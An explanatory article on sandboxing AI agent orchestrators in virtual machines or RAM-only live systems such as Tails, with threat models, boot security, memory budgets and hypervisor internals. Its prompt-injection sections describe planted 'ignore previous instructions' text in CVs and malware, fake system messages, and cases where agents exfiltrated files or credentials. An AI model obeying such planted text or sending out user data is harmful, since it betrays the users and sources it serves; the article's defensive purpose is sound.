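# Running an AI agent orchestrator in an isolated virtual machine or a RAM-only operating system

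## What is being isolated, and from what

An AI agent orchestrator is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model itself only turns text into more text and cannot open a file, run a command or check whether it was right, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains. The orchestrator, which its makers often call a harness, gives the model these abilities. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Both began as tools for programmers, but their design doesn't limit them to programming.

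An orchestrator normally has the same permissions as the person who starts it, so if it makes a mistake or is deceived, it can affect anything that person can access. It can be isolated by running it in a virtual machine, which is a computer made of software inside the real one, or on an operating system that starts from a USB stick and keeps its changes in memory, so that they vanish at shutdown. The two approaches solve different problems. Many people seem to use no isolation. In a survey of 68 users of AI coding agents reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox, meaning any arrangement that limits what a program can touch. Prasakis recruited the respondents largely through his own contacts and treats the figure as anecdotal.

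### One task, step by step

Suppose an analyst asks Codex what the program in a certain folder does. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles such a question. The orchestrator first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the current folder and the permissions in force, and the analyst's question. It sends the prompt to the server where the model runs. The model returns either a final answer or a tool request, such as a shell command that lists the readable text inside the program. If the model requests a command, the orchestrator runs it on the analyst's machine, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then request a second command based on that output. A single task can involve hundreds of these cycles, and it ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool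 request.

The orchestrator executes the actions that the model proposes, so a dependable limit on harm has to be in the orchestrator or somewhere beneath it. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so a document that the model reads at step three goes to the model's server again at each later step, until the orchestrator shortens the history. With a commercial model, having an agent read a document means sending its text to a company, but a user can set Codex to use any server that offers the same interface, including one the user controls.

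The orchestrator holds data worth stealing. It needs a key or a login for the model service. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can also access the files in the project folder, run any command that the user could type, and keep a file of notes from earlier sessions, the first part of which it loads into each new session. It writes every message, tool use and result to a plaintext log in the user's home folder, and it copies files before changing them so that the user can undo an edit. These records are convenient for a programmer, but they can leave someone protecting a confidential source with several extra copies of the secret. Users can also attach more tools through MCP servers, which are helper programs that follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin warns that Codex's built-in sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that each MCP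 server has to enforce its own limits.

In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves file edits and shell commands one by one. Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in a different mode, in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Casperson explains in *Sandboxing local AI Agents* that people give up on manual approval because the questions come too often and many concern commands they cannot interpret. As a result, a model can write a new program and the orchestrator can run it before anyone has read any of the code.

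### Prompt injection

In ordinary programming, most files come from the user, colleagues or public projects that many people have looked at. High-risk work often begins with a file from an adversary or an unknown source. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in a file, page or message as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

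Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role and gives some roles priority over others, but the model still predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate the problem, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do. In the worst case, he says, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. He also cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent processing malware should have only the privileges one would grant to the malware's author.

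Estimates of how often such attacks succeed vary widely. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack generally counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. Contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so the rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in the wild. A smaller and more recent test, *AutoRedClaw* (2026), tried 30 cases of planted text on two coding agents, and seven succeeded on Codex (23.3%) and five on Claude Code (16.7%). These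 results can't predict the rate for a particular machine, but all the measured rates are above zero, and a person who feeds hostile files to an agent all day gives attackers many tries.

An agent can also do damage without reading a hostile file. InfoQ (2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that looks for planted text in files would have missed this attack because the instruction came from the legitimate user. Anthropic's engineers accept that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail, and they put most of their effort into containment, which means limiting what the agent can do. Prasakis goes further and designs his sandbox as if the agent were an adversary with full control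 of everything inside it, so it no longer matters whether the cause was an injected instruction, a careless user or the model's own error.

### Three users

The malware analyst has the best-documented problem. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample containing text that tells any AI reader to forget its instructions and report that it found no malware. This failed on both OpenAI models the researchers tried. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes much more capable Mac spyware, which carries 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, exhausted memory and full disks. The messages imitate the text an orchestrator puts around a sample and are meant to make the model abandon or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS gives no success rate.

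*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports tests of two models on 20 harmless programs built for the purpose. Text planted in the programs led the models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, compared with none of 40 for clean versions. Marking the text as mere data reduced this to 15. A fixed check outside the model then refused all 15 and still allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst. In a separate test with real analysis tools and a short list of permitted actions, neither model made an unsafe proposal in 32 sessions. The model's surroundings evidently matter a lot for preventing unsafe actions, but they do less to protect its verdict. If fake error messages persuade the model to give up on a sample, the analyst gets a bad answer even if the machine is perfectly isolated.

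A reporter who uses an agent to summarize a leaked contract has a different worry, which is exposing the person who supplied it. The contract may contain planted text, but even an innocent document can identify its source, and summarizing it leaves copies in the orchestrator's log and on the model company's server. Someone may also have tampered with the reporter's laptop, or the reporter may soon have to hand it over at a border.

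The third user is an investigator with a seized disk who asks an agent to find all correspondence with a certain company. The disk's owner could have written anything on it, including instructions to an AI system. The investigator must also be able to show later that the disk's contents did not change, but an agent with write permission may change them by unpacking an archive in place or repairing a damaged file.

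### Hosts, guests and live systems

The host is the physical computer and the system software that controls it. The kernel, the core of that software, manages memory, devices and permissions. Code that takes over the kernel can generally read and alter everything running on top of it.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. Programs inside it may see only their own files and network connection, but they use the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel may let them out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The operating system and programs inside it are called the guest. Software called the hypervisor runs guests and keeps their memory separate, with the processor's help. Prasakis also distinguishes mainly between isolation with a shared kernel and isolation with a separate one. He rates containers below microVMs, which are virtual machines with very few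 virtual devices, but he leaves open how the policy controls built into macOS compare.

A live system, such as Tails, is an operating system that starts from removable media, usually a USB stick, without being installed on the internal disk. A RAM-only live system keeps all changes in memory and loses them at shutdown unless the user saves them elsewhere. During the session, a live system replaces the computer's usual operating system, but it does not by itself separate the agent from the session's other programs, which share its kernel.

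Running an agent in a virtual machine can also mean either running the whole agent there or running only the code it executes there. In the original design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the whole agent ran in the guest, with access to one selected folder from the host. InfoQ reports that Anthropic later moved the agent loop to the host to make it more reliable and left only code execution in the guest. Anthropic now keeps this arrangement for existing desktop installations. In it, the part that reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages runs directly on the user's computer, controlled by a permission system.

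### Four aims

People who isolate an agent may be after any of four things:

1. To protect the host from the agent, so that code in the enclosure cannot read, change or destroy anything outside it.
2. To protect the work from a compromised host, when the computer's own system may already contain spyware.
3. To leave no trace on the computer for someone who examines it afterwards.
4. To control what leaves over the network, including stolen files and attacks on other people's machines.

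Prasakis describes two boundaries, a "south" one between the sandbox and the host and a "north" one between the sandbox and the outside world. These correspond to the first and fourth aims. His threat model omits the second and third because he assumes that the agent is the danger and the user's computer is sound. That assumption is reasonable for a programmer at a desk, but it leaves out most of the reporter's difficulties.

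A case from January 2026 shows how different the aims are. Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker. The code ran in a virtual machine, and Willison (2026) explains that outgoing web traffic could go only to a list of approved addresses. Anthropic's own service was on the list. The hidden text supplied a key to the attacker's account with that service, and the agent uploaded the files there. The Decoder adds that the attack needed no human approval and worked on both Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and its weakest model.

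The first aim was met throughout, as the attack did not need to break out of the virtual machine and did not harm the host's own system. The virtual machine did not help with the second aim, since spyware on the host could have read the same folder at any time, or with the third, since the user's files and the installed program were on the computer's ordinary disk. The fourth aim failed because the rules allowed the connection that the attack used. Anthropic acknowledges in its current safety advice for Cowork that isolation protects the computer and the network from the code Claude runs but does not change what Claude can read or do with the access it has.

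A RAM-only live system would have changed the result for the third aim but made the theft no harder. Casperson's home-made virtual machine for Claude Code keeps the host's saved credentials out of the guest, so the agent can't use them to publish code in the user's name. However, the guest still has the key to the model service, a shared code folder in which every edit immediately appears on the host, and an open internet connection. He admits that the agent could send the key away, and says that his design does not attempt to protect against malicious prompts.

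## Starting from external media and working in memory

Spyware in a computer's usual operating system does not run during a live session, and the session need not write to the internal disk. A live system can therefore serve the second and third aims, protecting work from a compromised host and leaving no trace. How well it does so depends on the order in which the software loads and on what the user lets the session access afterwards.

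### From firmware to desktop

The firmware runs first. It prepares the hardware and then looks for an operating system, normally on the internal disk, unless the user presses a key to open a boot menu and picks the stick. The firmware then loads the stick's boot loader, a small program that loads the kernel and a temporary set of files called the initramfs into memory. The kernel starts, and scripts in the initramfs search for the rest of the system.

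Debian, the Linux distribution on which Tails is based, has a standard set of such scripts. According to their manual page, Ubuntu's *live-boot*, they search the attached media for a folder named "live" that holds an image of the whole system. The image is often in the Squashfs format, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Squashfs 4.0 Filesystem* describes as compressed and read-only. Desktop programs constantly write settings, logs and temporary files, so the scripts lay a writable layer over the read-only image. This layer is in tmpfs, a file system that keeps its files in memory, and by default it can grow to half the computer's RAM.

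The two layers look like one set of files. When a program opens a file, the kernel looks in the writable layer first and then in the image. If a program changes a file that came with the image, the kernel copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. If a program deletes such a file, the kernel adds a marker that hides the original. The image never changes and, according to the Linux kernel documentation, does not need to be writable. At shutdown the writable layer is lost, and the next session starts from the original image.

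In most live systems, only the changes stay in memory. The program files remain on the USB stick, and the kernel reads them as it needs them, keeps recent ones in spare memory, and may drop them and read them again later. People often describe this arrangement wrongly, as Neowin's *Tails 7.2 released with upgraded Linux kernel, Tor Browser and more* does when it says that Tails "runs entirely from the computer's RAM". The shutdown procedure described in Tails' *Memory erasure* relies on a background program that, from start-up onwards, locks into memory every file the erasure will need, which would be pointless if the whole system were already there.

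The USB stick normally has to stay plugged in. Although the image format is read-only, an ordinary stick is writable, so code with enough rights can rewrite it.

Live-boot also has a "toram" option that copies the whole medium into memory before the system starts. According to Pen Drive Linux's *Ubuntu toram*, the Ubuntu image must fit in memory, and starting takes longer. Once the desktop appears, the user can usually remove the stick. Live Systems Project's *live-tools* includes a tool that does the same copying from a running session. Removing the stick before running untrusted code prevents an agent from tampering with it. This doesn't suit Tails well, because Tails shuts down if the stick is removed while it is running.

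### Tails: disks, storage and network

Tails sends its internet traffic through Tor, a network that passes each connection through three relays with different operators, so no single relay knows both who is connecting and where to. The newest version in Tails' *News* is 7.17.1, an emergency release that removed an ad blocker with a serious flaw. Since September 2026, Tails has published a regular release every two weeks to keep pace with Firefox, so a stick left unused for two months is about four releases behind. Tails' *System requirements and recommended USB sticks* lists 3 GB of memory, an 8 GB stick and a 64-bit PC processor, and excludes Macs with Apple's own chips. The memory figure was 2 GB before Tails 7.0, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Tails 7.0 Announced*.

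According to Tails' *Design*, the system doesn't use file systems on the computer's internal disks unless the user asks it to, and it doesn't open removable drives automatically. It also avoids swap, the disk space an operating system uses when memory runs short, because swap could leave parts of a leaked contract on a laptop's disk long after shutdown. Tails replaces the command that turns swap on with a dummy that does nothing. Other live systems may still use swap. Arch Linux's manual page for tmpfs says that its files can go to swap by default, and that the option to prevent this was added in Linux 6.4. Anyone who builds their own RAM-only system should check whether swap is on and whether tmpfs can use it.

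Running Tails inside a virtual machine undoes much of this. The host manages the guest's memory and may write any part of it to its own swap space, and nothing inside Tails would show that this had happened. Spyware on the host can also record what the user types. Tails tries to detect a virtual machine and warns the user when it finds one.

Users who need to keep data can create an encrypted area that fills the rest of the stick. Tails' *Persistent Storage* warns that this area is not hidden, so anyone who has the stick can see that it exists and may force or trick the owner into giving up the passphrase. The area is encrypted with LUKS, the Linux standard. The weakest point is usually the passphrase, and Tails recommends using five to seven random words. Tails' *Weak cryptographic parameters in LUKS1* urges people with older storage to upgrade to LUKS2.

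Persistent Storage is a good place for an orchestrator's settings, its key to the model service and the weights of a local model, but not for its plaintext log, which would then survive shutdown. The encryption protects the log only while the storage is locked. Once the user unlocks it, an agent running as that user can generally read whatever the user can read there, so a reporter with two sensitive projects is better off keeping each on its own USB stick.

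The firewall in Tails blocks all outgoing internet traffic except Tor's, with a few documented exceptions. An orchestrator that is not configured to use Tor fails safely because it cannot connect to the internet. LWN explains that one exception, the Unsafe Browser, bypasses Tor so that the user can reach the login page of a hotel or café network. The firewall also allows local network traffic, so an agent can reach printers, the router and other computers on the same network.

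Tor hides the user's network address from the model company, but not the text of the prompts or the account that sent them, and the company's records remain after the session ends. Some sites also refuse connections from Tor. Tor does little for the fourth aim, controlling what leaves the system, because an agent tricked into sending out a file can send it through Tor.

### Clearing the memory

The contents of memory chips fade over seconds or minutes after the power stops, more slowly if the chips are cold. In a cold boot attack, someone who seizes a laptop quickly enough restarts it with their own software, or moves the chips to another machine, and reads what is left. The key to an unlocked Persistent Storage is an attractive target.

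Tails counters it with a kernel setting that overwrites memory with zeroes as soon as a program frees it, so closing an application clears most of its data. The writable layer is harder to clear because its files occupy memory for as long as the layer is in use. At shutdown, Tails deletes the files in the layer, switches back to a copy of the initramfs and detaches the layer. The kernel then zeroes the freed memory. An external audit showed that the first version of this feature erased only memory that was already free, leaving the session's files recoverable. A second version started a fresh kernel to do the overwriting, but it was so unreliable that the developers removed it in Tails 3.0.

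Pulling out the USB stick has the same effect as shutting down, but is faster. A small program detects the removal and forces an emergency shutdown that erases memory. Tails advises people with Persistent Storage to pull out the stick only in an emergency, since doing so can damage the storage and lose data.

The program that watches for the USB stick's removal does not run while the computer is asleep, so taking the stick out of a sleeping laptop does not trigger the memory erasure. Even a normal shutdown leaves some of the kernel's own memory unerased. If the computer suddenly loses power, the erasure never runs, and the user has to rely on the data in the memory chips fading before anyone can read it. Erasure does not affect disks, so anything the user or the agent wrote to an internal disk or a second USB drive remains there.

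### An agent with administrator rights

An agent with administrator rights in a live system may be able to mount the computer's internal disks, read and alter their contents, and attack the firmware. The disks are still connected to the computer, and the live system does not use them only because it is configured that way, which an administrator can change.

For this reason Tails starts without an administration password, and the user can set one only on the welcome screen, before the session begins. According to Tails' *Administration password*, an attacker who learns the password could watch everything the user does, find the computer's network address, open the Persistent Storage, read and write the internal disk, and make lasting changes to the stick. Tails' *Accessing the internal hard disk* adds that malware could use a mounted disk to install itself on the usual operating system, and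 that private files on the disk could reveal who the user is. If the usual system is hibernating, merely accessing its disk may corrupt it. Starting a seized computer from external media also carries risks for the evidence.

Agents often try to install extra tools, which in Tails usually requires the administration password. An agent running in the user's session is well placed to capture that password when the user types it. It is safer to put the necessary tools in the user's own folder before the agent starts and leave the password unset.

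The barrier can fail even without a password. In mid-2026 Tails fixed three kernel flaws that could give an ordinary application administrator privileges. The first fix came in the emergency release Tails 7.8.1, the second in 7.9.1 (Tails, *New Release*, 2026), and the third in 7.10.1. Tails rates such attacks as unlikely or very unlikely, and within reach only of a strong attacker such as a government or a hacking firm. For two of the three flaws, it describes an attacker who must first find another flaw in an application to get code running. That reasoning doesn't carry over to an orchestrator, which runs code as part of its job. An attacker may be able to choose that code simply by planting instructions in a document, and would then need only the kernel flaw.

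Removing a computer's internal disk keeps an agent from altering it more reliably than any password does. SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to newsrooms, has journalists open submissions on a computer that starts only from a dedicated Tails drive and never joins a network. SecureDrop's *Set up the Secure Viewing Station* recommends removing that computer's internal disks and wireless hardware. An agent on such a machine can't alter an internal disk or send anything over a network, whatever its privileges. It also can't reach a hosted model, so the model has to fit in the computer's own memory.

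### Infected installers, Secure Boot and firmware

All of this assumes that neither the stick nor the computer was already compromised. Tails' *Reducing risks when using untrusted computers* warns that a compromised computer can corrupt a Tails stick while creating it, so the user should install from a trusted system and never plug the stick in while another operating system is running. The developers know of no virus that infects Tails, but accept that someone could write one. Checking the download's digital signature helps only if the computer used for the check is not compromised. It also makes sense not to let orchestrators on the everyday system prepare the stick.

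Secure Boot deals with part of the problem by having the firmware check a boot loader's digital signature before running it. The firmware checks the signature against a list of accepted certificates and a list of revoked software, which together determine which code can run before the operating system starts, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. The boot loader then normally checks the kernel in the same way. Code that passes has been signed by someone with an accepted key and has not been revoked, but it may still have flaws.

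On many Linux systems, signature checking also stops at the kernel, so the initramfs and the compressed system image go unchecked. Live-boot can check the image in two ways. It can compare checksums with a list stored on the same medium, which detects a damaged stick but not tampering by an attacker who also rewrites the list. It can also use dm-verity, which checks the image against a single root hash as the kernel reads it and can require a valid signature on that hash.

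The Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a computer without the replacements will still start and operate normally but will miss new protections for the early part of start-up. Tails has warned users of affected computers since version 7.7 in April 2026. Tails' *Secure Boot certificates update* says that some future version will no longer start on these computers. The user can then update the computer from its regular operating system or switch off Secure Boot, which lets Tails start but removes the signature check.

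Measured boot keeps a record and blocks nothing. Before each component runs, the one before it computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes, and sends the hash to a security chip called a TPM. The chip combines it with what it already holds:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Software cannot set the register to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and their order. Another computer can compare that value with the expected one, or the chip can withhold a disk key unless the value matches. Either check catches some things that Secure Boot allows, such as an old boot loader with a valid signature and a known flaw. These checks are less useful for a USB stick that moves between computers, because each computer produces different values and the user rarely has a trusted record to compare them with.

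Neither method proves that the firmware can be trusted, because both depend on it. The firmware performs the first signature check and usually supplies the first measurements, so altered firmware can skip the check or report the fingerprint of a clean boot loader while running a different one. In some computers, the processor verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. This makes the firmware harder to replace, but validly signed firmware with an exploitable bug still passes.

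Sources disagree about how much this should worry Tails users. *Reducing risks when using untrusted computers* says that no operating system can protect against a firmware attack, and that some such attacks work remotely. It cites a demonstration in which the security firm LegbaCore stole encryption keys and emails from Tails through infected firmware. It also describes these attacks as complicated and expensive, and reports no known attacks of this kind on actual Tails users. *Tails Hardware* (2016), a post on the developers' mailing list, is much more pessimistic. It quotes a claim that almost any computer has at least one publicly known and exploitable firmware flaw, because hardly any organization manages firmware updates, and concludes that Tails is "completely useless on insecure hardware". It adds that the USB stick has its own firmware.

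The post is ten years old, and many manufacturers now deliver firmware updates through the operating system. "Useless" also goes too far, since a live system still protects against ordinary spyware on the disk, which is much more common. But the post is right that infected firmware has more control than any software running above it. A computer that has once run hostile code with administrator rights is therefore no longer a safe place to start an agent from a clean USB stick, because restarting clears the writable layer but leaves the firmware unchanged.

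### A memory budget

In a RAM-only system, programs and saved files share the same memory, and a local model uses a lot of it. The model's weights are the numerical parameters that make it up, and their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters take about 4 GB and 70 billion take about 35 GB.

The model also needs working memory that grows with the length of the conversation. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers might store two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), at 2 bytes per number. That is 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 4.2 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. An agent reading long documents or the output of analysis tools can reach that length quickly.

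Memory use also depends on where the model file is stored. If it is in Persistent Storage, the program can read the weights from the stick and hold one copy in memory. If the user downloaded it during the session, the file is in the writable layer, which is already in memory, so a program that loads its own copy uses twice as much. The comparison below assumes a 16 GB laptop with 3 GB set aside for Tails and its ordinary applications.

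| | Model file on the stick | Model file in the writable layer, loaded as a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Installed memory | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Tails and applications | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Weights, 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Conversation of 32,000 tokens | 4.2 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Left for logs, unpacked files and tools | 4.8 GB | 0.8 GB |

On another live system, copying the whole image into memory with the "toram" option would reduce the figure in the last row by another gigabyte or more.

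The 70-billion-parameter model does not fit in memory. A program could in principle keep the weights on the stick and read them again for each token. According to Tails' hardware advice, good sticks reach 100 MB per second or more, and the USB 3.0 maximum is around 500. At those speeds, reading 35 GB would take between 70 seconds and nearly six minutes per token, so a reply of 300 tokens would take between about six hours and a little over a day.

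Speed is a problem even for the small model, because Nvidia and AMD Radeon graphics cards often do not work in Tails, so the model has to run on the main processor. The firewall allows connections to the local network, so the user could instead run the model on a second computer with a suitable card. That computer would receive everything the agent reads and would need the same protection as the first.

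Logs and unpacked archives can use up the remaining 4.8 GB in an afternoon. The default limit on the writable layer does not prevent this, because it allows 8 GB of files on a 16 GB machine. Together with the system, the weights and the conversation, that comes to 19.2 GB, so memory runs out well before the layer reaches its limit. If the model file is on the stick, the machine may first slow down as the kernel repeatedly drops parts of the weights from memory and reads them back. The kernel then starts killing programs to free memory, and the model is likely to be among them because it is the largest. Killing programs does not remove files, though. The Linux kernel documentation on tmpfs warns that a machine with an oversized memory file system will deadlock, because the kernel's out-of-memory handler cannot free that memory. A user who builds a live system for this work can set a lower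 limit with one of live-boot's start-up options. A write beyond that limit fails with an error, which is easier to recover from than a frozen computer.

If the computer freezes or loses power, everything in the writable layer is lost, including the agent's unfinished work and the log of what it did. A reporter may want this, but an analyst or investigator will usually need the log. The orchestrator then has to copy it at intervals to an encrypted drive, which becomes a lasting trace that someone could find.

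## How a virtual machine separates the agent from the host

An agent with administrator rights in a live system can reach the computer's internal disk because the disk is still attached. In a virtual machine, the agent's operating system runs on virtual hardware, which need not include the internal disk. An agent that becomes administrator there controls the guest's kernel, virtual disk and virtual network card. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the separation or a connection the user made on purpose, such as a shared folder.

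### One instruction

Suppose an agent in a Linux guest runs a script that counts the names in a leaked contract. Nearly all of the script's instructions copy, add or compare numbers. The processor executes these instructions directly, as fast as it would for a program on the host, and no host software inspects them.

Intel and AMD processors have a special mode for running guests. The hypervisor lists the operations that the guest may not perform itself, then switches the processor into this mode. The guest's kernel can still manage its own programs as usual. When it tries something on the list, such as sending a command to a device, the processor stops the guest, saves its state and returns control to the hypervisor. This is called an exit. The hypervisor carries out a safe equivalent, or has the virtual machine monitor do so, and resumes the guest.

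Exits are slow. *Accelerating Two-Dimensional Page Walks for Virtualized Systems* reports that one can take up to thousands of processor cycles. Programs that mostly calculate cause few exits and can lose less than 5% of their speed, while programs that constantly use the disk or network lose more.

Even if the script exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel and becomes administrator, the processor stays in guest mode and the hypervisor's list still applies.

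### One memory access

Each program has its own virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps page tables that map them to physical addresses in memory, usually in 4 KB blocks called pages. A virtual machine adds a second translation. The guest's kernel controls the first, from guest virtual to guest physical addresses, and the hypervisor controls the second, from guest physical to host physical addresses. Intel calls the hypervisor's tables extended page tables, and AMD calls them nested page tables.

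The University of Washington's *Lecture* on memory virtualization gives a small example. The host keeps the first gigabyte of memory, and guests 1 and 2 get the second and third. Each guest has physical addresses from 0 to 1 GB. When a program in guest 2 reads guest physical address 0.5 GB, the second translation turns it into host physical address 2.5 GB. The guest's kernel can write anything into its own tables, but the processor passes every result through the hypervisor's tables, which have no entry that maps guest 2 to the host's gigabyte or guest 1's. Accessing an address with no entry causes an exit to the hypervisor.

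The price is a longer search. Page tables form a tree, commonly with four levels, so an ordinary computer needs four table reads to translate an address. In a guest, each of the guest's own tables is at a guest physical address, which the processor must translate before it can read the table:

1. To read the guest's top-level table, the processor makes four reads in the hypervisor's tables to find it and a fifth to read the entry.
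2. It does the same for the guest's other three levels, which brings the total to 20 reads.
3. The last entry gives the guest physical address of the data. Translating that takes four more reads, for a total of 24.

With n levels in the guest's tables and m in the hypervisor's, the number of reads is nm + n + m. Some newer processors support five levels, and using five in both sets of tables gives 35 reads.

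The full search is rare because the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer, and searches the tables only when an address is missing from it. In simulations published in 2008, Bhargava and colleagues counted between 18 and 294 misses per 100,000 instructions, depending on the program. Without further caching, a search in a guest took about four times as long as an ordinary one. A larger, 2 MB page removes one level of tables, so the longest search falls to 15 reads if the guest and the hypervisor both use pages of that size.

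This has little effect on an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a hosted model, but it matters more for a local model running on the guest's processor. The 4 GB of weights in the earlier memory budget occupy about a million 4 KB pages but only about 1,900 2 MB pages, so large pages are worth enabling.

### One disk or network request

When the agent saves a note, the guest's file system determines which blocks of the virtual disk to write. A driver in the guest then puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory, giving the block number and the location of the data, and signals the virtual disk. The signal causes an exit to the hypervisor, which notifies the virtual machine monitor. The monitor reads the queue, checks that the request lies within the virtual disk, and has the host's kernel write the data to the file that holds the disk's contents. Finally, the monitor marks the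 request as done and notifies the guest.

A network packet also goes through a queue to the monitor, and then to a virtual network interface on the host. Most modern virtual machines use virtio, an open standard for these queues, which is simpler than imitating a real disk controller or network card.

These requests, unlike the script's arithmetic, make host software interpret data that the guest has written. If the monitor does not check a length or an address properly, a hostile guest may be able to make it write in the wrong place. The amount and quality of device code therefore matter a great deal. Agache, Brooker and colleagues report in *Firecracker* (2020) that QEMU, a widely used monitor, supports more than 40 emulated devices, including USB, video and sound. Firecracker, the monitor they built at Amazon Web Services (AWS), had virtual disks and network cards, a serial port and part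 of a keyboard controller. Its whole virtual disk implementation took about 1,400 lines of code.

A virtual machine can give its guest a virtual disk and no access to host folders. The guest can then only read and write numbered blocks, so it never directly reaches the host's file system code, which is large and complicated. Most people who run agents want a shared folder anyway. With one, the guest sends requests to open, rename or delete files, and host software performs them on the real files. This exposes more host code, and if the agent deletes a file in the folder, the host loses it too. A reporter who wants an agent to summarize one contract, for example, can avoid sharing a folder by attaching a copy of the contract to the guest on a separate read-only virtual disk.

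### Graphics cards and the IOMMU

A local model runs much faster on a graphics card, but a simple virtual display does not give the guest the card's computing power. The user can instead assign the real card to the guest, whose driver then controls it directly.

Graphics cards read and write memory without going through the processor's page tables. The guest's driver has only guest physical addresses to give the card. In the University of Washington's example, if guest 2 told the card to write at 0.5 GB, the card would write into the host's own first gigabyte. An IOMMU prevents this by translating the device's addresses, as the second set of page tables does for the processor, and by blocking access to memory outside the guest.

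The IOMMU cannot always separate neighbouring devices, so it puts those it cannot separate into one group, which the user should assign as a whole. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested AI-driven malware in a closed laboratory network. Five of their 33 target machines had a graphics card, and they put each card in its own group. They accept that direct assignment weakens the boundary. Agache and colleagues say that AWS's standard virtual machines use direct assignment for fast disk and network access, so Guan and colleagues' claim that cloud providers avoid it for untrusted work is too broad. But direct assignment does make the boundary depend on the card, its firmware and the IOMMU's configuration as well. A guest with full control of a card may also be able to alter the card's firmware, and deleting the guest would not undo that.

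The user can avoid direct assignment by keeping the card and the model on the host and letting the agent query the model over the network. Guan and colleagues also had such a service, a small forwarder that accepted requests for the model and offered no access to files or a command line. The host's model server has to process whatever text the guest sends, but the guest never controls the card.

### Containers, gVisor, QEMU and Firecracker

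A container has none of this machinery. Its programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections directly from the host's kernel. A filter can block calls the container should not need, but filtering everything dangerous is hard because ordinary software uses so many calls. Agache and colleagues cite a count of 224 different system calls for a typical 2015 Ubuntu installation. Blocking more of them makes the container safer but breaks programs. This is a particular problem with an agent because nobody knows in advance what it will install.

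gVisor, from Google, puts another kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program on the host that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. When it needs the host's kernel, for example to read a disk, it makes a restricted and filtered call, as Docker, the company that popularized containers, explains. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* compares the result to a virtual machine's two kernels, although gVisor is not a virtual machine.

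QEMU and Firecracker both run complete guest operating systems. On Linux, both normally use KVM, the hypervisor built into the kernel, and they differ mainly in the virtual devices they provide to the guest.

| | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | Host software the agent's code can reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel, apart from blocked calls | Strict filters break programs |
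| gVisor | gVisor's own, running as a program on the host | gVisor, and the host's kernel through gVisor's filtered calls | Linux only; some programs may not work |
| QEMU | The guest's | KVM and QEMU's virtual devices | More device code and memory use |
| Firecracker | The guest's | KVM and a few virtual devices | Linux hosts only; no Windows guests or graphics cards |

In the 2020 paper, Firecracker started a guest with a minimal Linux kernel and began running application code in under 125 milliseconds, or 150 with the kernel and system files used in production. It needed about 3 MB of memory on top of the guest's own, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. QEMU took about twice as long to start as a preconfigured Firecracker process. The guest kernel affected startup time more than the virtual machine monitor did, as Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds.

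Cloud Native Now reports the project's current figures as under 125 milliseconds, under 5 MiB of overhead and up to 150 new microVMs per second on one host. These are the same limits as in the 2020 paper, so they are probably design targets the project still meets rather than new measurements.

The paper puts Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of code and QEMU at over 1.4 million, a ratio of 28 to 1. But both also need KVM, whose 120,000 lines bring the ratio down to about 9 to 1, and both rely on the rest of the host's kernel. Much of QEMU's code supports devices and processors that a particular guest never uses.

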